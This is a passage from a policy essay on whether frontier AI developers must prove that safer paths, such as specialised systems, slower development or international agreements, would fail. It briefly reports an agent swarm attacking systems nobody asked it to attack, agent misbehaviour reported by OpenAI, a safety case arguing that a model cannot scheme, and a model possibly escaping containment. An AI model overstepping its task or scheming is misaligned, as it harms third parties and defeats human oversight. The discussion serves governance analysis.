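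The Knight essay supports the objection on different grounds, arguing that in a liberal democracy the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to build certain models limits freedom, whereas paying for research on defences does not. The essay favours measures that would help whatever AI turns out to be, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger defences against cyberattacks. It also supports screening purchases of materials for biological weapons, which would work against terrorists whether or not they used AI.

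In effect, this applies the least-restrictive-alternative test to the regulator. A state that wanted developers to prove necessity would first have to explain why those milder measures weren't enough. That seems fair, and the state can meet its burden before developers have to meet theirs. Congress first decided that wetlands deserve protection, and builders then had to show that no other site would do. A government could likewise justify a licensing law with evidence about the risks of frontier models as a class, and each developer would then have to justify its own model.

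The principle about reasonable people also supports both sides, since someone could reasonably reject being exposed to the developer's risk. The essay gives reasons to doubt that the risk is serious. One is that a system that misread its instructions would fail at minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. The swarm of agents that attacked systems nobody had asked it to attack suggests that minor tasks don't reveal every failure, though one such incident is still weak evidence for the risk of a takeover.

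### When the burden amounts to a ban

No one knows how to prove that a very capable model is safe, and proving that every safer path would fail looks even harder. If the law required such proof and officials enforced it literally, development would stop. If they enforced it loosely, developers would submit thousands of pages that nobody could check, and only companies with large compliance departments would survive.

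Some supporters of placing the burden on developers accept that it may stop a project that nobody can yet show to be safe, and think the rule is working properly when it does. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a single joint project should have to show that its risks are below an acceptable threshold. It concedes that a watertight case for a very advanced model may be impossible before training begins, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary.

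Others deny that the burden is so heavy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is a common misconception that precaution demands absolute certainty. The proponent has to prove safety only to a certain threshold, just as opponents have to prove harm to a certain threshold when the burden is theirs. Google DeepMind has already tried to show that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro is safe in this way. The company argued that a model could cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims only if it had both top human-level stealth and enough awareness of its situation. It then argued from tests on substitute tasks that Gemini lacked at least one of these. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) calls the argument unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a frontier model.

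So a developer can at least try to meet the burden for some models. But an argument that relies on a model's inability to do something no longer holds once the model can do it, and Google DeepMind avoided the harder task of showing that Gemini has the right aims. Developers could manage to prove necessity only under a limit like Judge Ebel's, which would have them answer the alternatives that critics propose, not every conceivable one.

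Koplin and Selgelid distrust this way of arguing. In *Burden of proof in bioethics* (2015), they describe a common strategy in which someone sketches an initial case for a policy, says that opponents carry the burden of proof, and treats the policy as justified when they fail to meet it. They find this strategy in debates over organ sales, human enhancement and the precautionary principle. In their view, the burden ultimately falls on policymakers, who have to choose the policy best supported by reasons.

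The criticism applies to both sides of the AI debate. A critic who says that developers must prove necessity, knowing that they can't, is arguing for a pause without giving reasons for one, and a developer who says that critics must prove a safer path would work is arguing for going ahead in the same way. Anyone who wants either result should defend it directly. The criticism is weaker against a burden justified by its own reasons, such as the lack of consent, because those reasons can be disputed like any others. Policymakers may also find the case evenly balanced after weighing everything, and there may then be a good reason to decide against one side.

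### One company among several

Even a burden of proof that works perfectly may achieve little if it binds only one company. Suppose five developers are racing and a regulator stops one. If the other four reach the same capabilities a month later, stopping that company has avoided hardly any risk. In the formula, its *L*₁ is close to zero, which seems to favour letting it go ahead.

But *L*₂ shrinks as well, because if the other four companies carry on, patients get their cures a month late at worst. If stopping one company removes 5 per cent of the danger and 5 per cent of the benefit, a ratio of 9 to 1 doesn't change, and the threshold stays at 90 per cent. A developer can't consistently claim both that its restraint would make no difference and that people would die because of it.

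The objection does show that the burden should fall on all developers together, through a law or an agreement. A national law would not bind rivals abroad. Druzin and colleagues answer that precaution also obliges governments to cooperate. In 2001 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that "prudence and caution" required Ireland and Britain to exchange information about the risks of a British nuclear plant. However, exchanging information is a much weaker commitment than a joint limit on AI, and without such a limit, a country that stopped its own companies might only change who develops the technology first.

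The symmetry doesn't hold if a developer is more careful than its rivals, as Amodei claims Anthropic is. Stopping that developer would then remove more of the benefit than of the danger, and might even add to the danger. Amodei's recruitment stories are the main evidence he has offered that Anthropic's presence makes such a difference.

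## What evidence could show that safer paths would fail

If the law required a developer to prove necessity, the developer would have to take each safer path that critics proposed, say in advance what result would count as failure, and then demonstrate that result. Stories about recruitment would do little to meet that requirement. Critics mostly propose specialised systems, slower development or an agreement between competitors. By December 2026 there was some evidence about all of these, though less than a court would want.

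Whether anyone has tried a safer path matters, as it did when Massachusetts defended its abortion-clinic law. A serious attempt that fell short is direct evidence. Without an attempt, a developer can offer only a forecast. That forecast may be right, but it isn't supported by the fact that an untried path has never worked.

### Specialised systems

To show that a specialised system would fail, a developer could test it against a general-purpose model on the same task and publish both scores, along with each system's cost and development time. A single comparison would prove little if the specialised system had a tenth of the budget, so the developer would also need to show that more money does not close the gap in scores.

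Hurricane forecasting shows how well a specialised system can do. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) reports that the US National Hurricane Center ranks a Google DeepMind weather model among its best tools, and that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Michael Lowry, 2026) compares the model with the center's official forecasts up to 6 September 2026. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30 per cent at five days, and their strength about as well.

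The official forecasters are hard to beat, since they presumably saw DeepMind's output before issuing their own forecasts. But they are people using weather models, so the comparison doesn't show that a general-purpose AI model would do worse. The comparison would still be enough for a critic who only had to name an alternative and offer some evidence for it. A developer could respond by testing a general model on storms in the next hurricane season, which would be fairly easy because forecasts can be checked within days.

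Weather forecasting suits specialised AI systems because scientists have decades of measurements to train them on and a clear way to score their forecasts. A system that only predicts storms is also among the safest kinds of AI, because it can't write malicious code or persuade anyone to run it.

Recent results in mathematics favour general models. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found it with Claude, the same model that customers use for programming. In October OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that the company had given the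 model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the 372 were roughly 9 per cent of those it tried.

Anyone with a specialised theorem prover, the safer alternative in this field, could have tried to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, but a general model resolved it first. This is good evidence that the safer path would fail, although the comparison was probably unfair because few builders of specialised provers can spend as much as Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI could remove much of the doubt by giving its 4,000 problems to a specialised prover with the same computing budget.

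A narrow program also contributed by checking the proof. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians can therefore trust the result without trusting Claude. A laboratory could take another safer path by running a general model in a sealed facility, releasing only the proofs that Lean has checked, and never selling access. That would prevent most misuse, though the model might still escape. A developer that wanted to sell such a model widely would have to explain why the sealed version was not enough.

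Medicine probably involves both kinds of task. Predicting a protein's shape is similar to predicting a storm's path, while deciding which experiment to run next may be more like searching for a proof. A developer that promises to cure most major diseases would have to divide that goal into tasks and make the comparison for each one. Perhaps only a few of those tasks need a general model.

### Slower development

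A slowdown fails if the extra time does not make AI safer, or if a less careful developer uses that time to get ahead. People can observe whether either happens once a developer slows down, as Anthropic did in November 2026.

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the files that contain what it has learned. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. *Anthropic announces six-week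 delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that he could extend the delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January.

The AI Futures Project thinks the delay will hardly affect how soon AI becomes dangerous. Lifland reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days in the project's model, but suspects that this estimate is slightly too low.

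The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates how quickly AI takes over the work of improving AI. It starts from METR's measurements of the length of programming tasks that AI systems can complete, and projects when they could do all of a developer's coding. It then estimates when they will match the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. After that, AI improves itself, and progress accelerates sharply if taste grows faster than new ideas become harder to find. The forecasters run the simulation many times with different assumptions, and the median is the middle result.

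In most of these runs, better software accounts for more of the progress than extra computing power does, which probably explains the tiny estimate. Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research, so in January it can start with better methods than it had in November and make up most of the lost time.

There are good reasons to distrust the dates this model produces. The project warns that only some of its assumptions rest on data and the others are intuitive guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) counts 33 parameters in the model and offers an alternative with eight, which gives the date in the title. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect AI to be able to replace all of a developer's human researchers in 2027. They admit that less than three months earlier, even their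 most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 per cent chance of the acceleration they now infer from METR's findings at Anthropic.

A blogger's version of the model, in *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), shows how much one guess can change the forecast. If AI learns only slowly to judge whether a research result will be valuable outside the laboratory, as ronbodkin assumed, AI that beats top experts at nearly everything arrives in February 2029. With the AI Futures Project's faster rate of learning, it arrives in June 2027.

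But the estimated delay is the difference between two runs of the same model, so an error that shifts both dates by two years may leave the delay almost unchanged. The estimate depends mainly on whether software drives progress. If large training runs matter more than the forecasters assume, the true delay could be several weeks, though hardly much more than six.

A delay of 2 to 3 days would also do much less harm than the full six weeks. At Bostrom's rate, three days correspond to at most about half a million deaths, instead of seven million.

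In the same group's work, other ways of slowing down have much larger effects. Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also find the effect modest, because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose instead capping the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable.

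| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic postpones one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks for automated AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all office work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
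| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months for automated AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all office work | Lifland |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research from January 2027 | About a year for the start of rapid self-improvement | Larsen and Dean |

The waiting periods have more effect because they repeat with every new model. A developer could therefore use the estimate of 2 to 3 days to argue against postponing a single training run while research continues, but not against slower development in general.

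The estimate also doesn't cover a joint pause. Suppose four companies would reach a dangerous capability after 10, 11, 12 and 13 months. If only the leader pauses for three months, the second company gets there after 11 months, so the capability arrives one month later than it would have. If all four pause, it arrives three months later. A joint pause could also cover research, which Anthropic's delay did not.

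People who want developers to slow down also call for coordination. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". According to a report summarised by Fudan University, a laboratory that pauses alone would fall behind its competitors without achieving its safety aims. The title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to a situation in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would be better off if they cooperated. One company's slowdown can't show what all of them would do under a binding agreement.

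It is harder to estimate how much the extra time would improve safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. In the model, moving some computing power from customers to safety research early on reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial risk is lower, without changing when capabilities arrive. The best rule that Gan tested also cuts capabilities research, but it reduces the chance of catastrophe by no more than one further percentage point.

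A developer could cite this result to argue that slowing down adds almost nothing. But it would have to concede that another safer path, serving customers less for a while, works nearly as well. The result also depends on assumed starting probabilities, and no developer could show that a 51 per cent chance of catastrophe is safe.

Any comparison with full speed should count the time lost to accidents. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that OpenAI has lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Parrack raises the possibility that a steadier developer might avoid some of these setbacks and lose little time overall, but one company's troubles are not enough to establish this.

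Anthropic's delay could provide better evidence if the company wrote down now which security and alignment standards it wants to meet by January. If it met them, slower development would have worked at least once. If it missed them after several extensions, a developer could fairly argue that more time would not solve the problem. Either way, a joint slowdown would remain untried.

### Agreements between competitors

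An agreement could fail because a rival rejects a serious offer, because the rival signs and then cheats, or because nobody could detect the cheating. The American and Chinese governments have not got far enough towards an agreement to test any of these possibilities.

In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary said the leaders wanted people involved in every military decision made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this.

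These accounts contain no offer to limit training, let alone a refusal or a breach. A developer that relied on the WTO's rule about uncertain talks would show only that no agreement is available yet, not that none is possible.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the upper limit. To enforce the limits, governments would trace AI chips through the supply chain, watch for unusual power consumption and inspect data centres. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

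Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. They believe their plan would work technically if governments adopted it today, but they admit that the political will is lacking and that new ways of developing AI could make the plan ineffective. A developer could cite the first admission as evidence that an agreement won't come soon. That evidence should count for less if the developer helped cause that lack of political will, just as the sale of a site Pyramid had never tried to buy did not count in Pyramid's favor.

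China's shortage of computing power affects how dangerous cheating would be. Parrack puts the American advantage at about nine to one. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Comparing two sites can't establish the gap between the countries, but both estimates suggest it is wide.

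According to Parrack, a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If so, it could slow down and still keep up. For example, if China had one unit of computing power and the United States had nine, and the United States matched China in putting half a unit into research, it would have 8.5 units left for other uses while China would have half a unit. This makes it harder to argue that any slowdown would give China the lead.

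The American advantage in computing power would shrink if China pooled its own in one project while American companies kept theirs separate. Computing power also does little to protect a lead if a rival can copy the result. Scher and colleagues think an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal model weights. Better security would therefore make an agreement less risky, and is one of the things Anthropic wants from its delay.

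Researchers have also studied whether outsiders could tell that a company had slowed down. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit on AI research requires checks on computing power, even if the limit doesn't mention it, because a company could otherwise break the rule on unmonitored machines.

Dean and Larsen (2026) describe such a check on a website with the same title as their proposal for a cap. A company would log every job run on its chips and sort the jobs by purpose. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. In their example, a developer under no limits uses 64 per cent of its computing power for capabilities research and 19 per cent for customers.

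Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. A company might run experiments on someone else's computers or label capabilities research as safety work. They argue that with further measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means six percentage points, a company's true figure could be 21 per cent when it reported 15, which would break the cap but is still only about a third of 64 per cent.

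So far these are designs and estimates. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 open research questions, including which computers would need monitoring during a halt. A trial at one willing developer would be a good start. One team could try to hide research from the auditors, and how often it succeeded would be evidence on whether an agreement could work.

### A necessity showing with invented numbers

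Suppose the risk of a catastrophic pandemic over the next ten years is 3 per cent. A developer offers a general-purpose system that would cut it to 1 per cent but add a 2 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe. A critic proposes a specialised system for designing vaccines, which would cut the pandemic risk to 1.5 per cent and add a 0.2 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe. These numbers are invented, and adding the two risks for each system ignores the small chance that both disasters happen.

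| Option | Pandemic risk | Added risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither system | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| General-purpose system | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Specialised system | 1.5% | 0.2% | 1.7% |

If only the stated goal counts, the general system is better than the critic's, at 1 per cent against 1.5, so the developer may reject the critic's system under Spece's version of the test. On total risk, the general system is worse, at 3 per cent against 1.7. It is no better than doing nothing, because it replaces one danger with another of the same size.

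Total risk is the better standard here. In constitutional cases, courts can judge whether an alternative works by the goal alone, because they examine the burden on rights separately. With AI, the measure can cause the same kind of harm it is meant to prevent, and a lower pandemic risk does not help someone who dies in an AI catastrophe.

The developer could still win on total risk by showing that its system adds less than 0.7 per cent, which would bring its total below 1.7 per cent. It might also object that a general system helps against more than pandemics. That system would then have to remove more than 1.3 percentage points of other danger that specialised systems could not. Offering both systems together would not help, because they would add 2.2 per cent between them even if they eliminated pandemics entirely.

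So far the example assumes that the specialised system works. If it fails, the pandemic risk stays at 3 per cent and the system still adds its 0.2, for a total of 3.2 per cent. Let *s* be the probability that it works. The expected total risk is then 1.7*s* + 3.2(1 − *s*), which is below the general system's 3 per cent when *s* is above about 13 per cent. The developer would therefore have to show that the specialised system is at least 87 per cent likely to fail. Weighing the two possible mistakes gives the same threshold.

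The general system's added risk would be the hardest of these figures to estimate. Records of past outbreaks and vaccine tests would support the pandemic figures to some extent, but there is no similar record for AI catastrophe. If the added risk could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent, the general system's total risk could be anywhere from 1.1 to 11 per cent. A developer therefore cannot establish necessity on the basis of total risk until evidence about the system's safety has narrowed that range.

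### Who decides, and for how long

Whoever judges the evidence that safer paths would fail should fix the goal and the period before anyone names alternatives, so that the developer can't tailor the goal to its own model. Critics and makers of specialised systems could then propose alternatives by a deadline, and the developer would have to refute them, as under Judge Ebel's rule. The developer should also disclose the options it considered and any tests of its own narrow tools.

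The judge would most naturally be a government agency. Amodei wants the government to be able to use a well-defined administrative process to block releases, training and internal use that present an unacceptable risk. Lifland agrees, but expects disputed judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is so immature. A government that wants to stay ahead of China, or to buy AI for its armed forces, may also be too ready to believe that a powerful model is necessary. The agency should therefore have to publish its reasons, and courts should be able to review them.

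Outside evaluators could check some of the developer's evidence. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff now had the employee-like access it had promised. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

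METR has already produced the kind of evidence a developer would need to show necessity. Lifland and colleagues report METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to (1.3 to 3 times is plausible), and its guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. With the right access, evaluators could also find out whether a company's narrow tools matched its general model, or what losses its managers privately expected from a delay. They would learn little about China's intentions. So far, companies have also chosen which evaluators get access, but a law could give that choice to an agency and have evaluators examine safer alternatives too.

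Motives are much harder to check. Anthropic has floated a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, but in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the call was genuine. An agency can leave such doubts unsettled and give more weight to statements against the speaker's interest, such as a developer's report that its narrow tool did just as well. The same applies to campaigners. Dean and Larsen want a slowdown, so their admission that the basic audit is too weak deserves more trust than their figure of 6 per cent.

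An agency could also score developers' forecasts. If a developer says a six-month pause would let a rival overtake it, the developer could record which model it expects the rival to release, and when. If the rival turned out to be a year behind, the agency would have reason to doubt the developer's next prediction.

Approval should be short, because the evidence goes out of date quickly. In 2004 the Supreme Court wanted newer facts about internet filters after five years, and AI is changing faster than filters were. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's model forecast the full automation of coding in about 2032, and eleven months later its forecasters expected AI to take over all of AI research in 2027. The European Commission approved the lead pigments for seven years, which would be far too long for AI. An approval could cover a single model and end when the developer wants to train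 the next one, or earlier if a specialised system catches up or rivals agree to slow down.

It should also lapse unless the agency renews it, so that developers don't gain from a slow decision the way makers of lead pigments did. Expiry has no effect on copies of a model whose weights are already public, so an agency should demand much stronger evidence before it lets a developer publish weights.

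Emergencies need a faster procedure. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers test each new version of a model for a fixed period, at first 10 days and perhaps eventually 90, before they use it for anything else. If a harmful model was already causing damage, an outside auditor could release one named version early, only to deal with that incident, and a public body would then have to confirm or revoke the decision within a set number of days. An agency could handle urgent claims of necessity the same way, by approving one model for one purpose until it had time to examine the alternatives.
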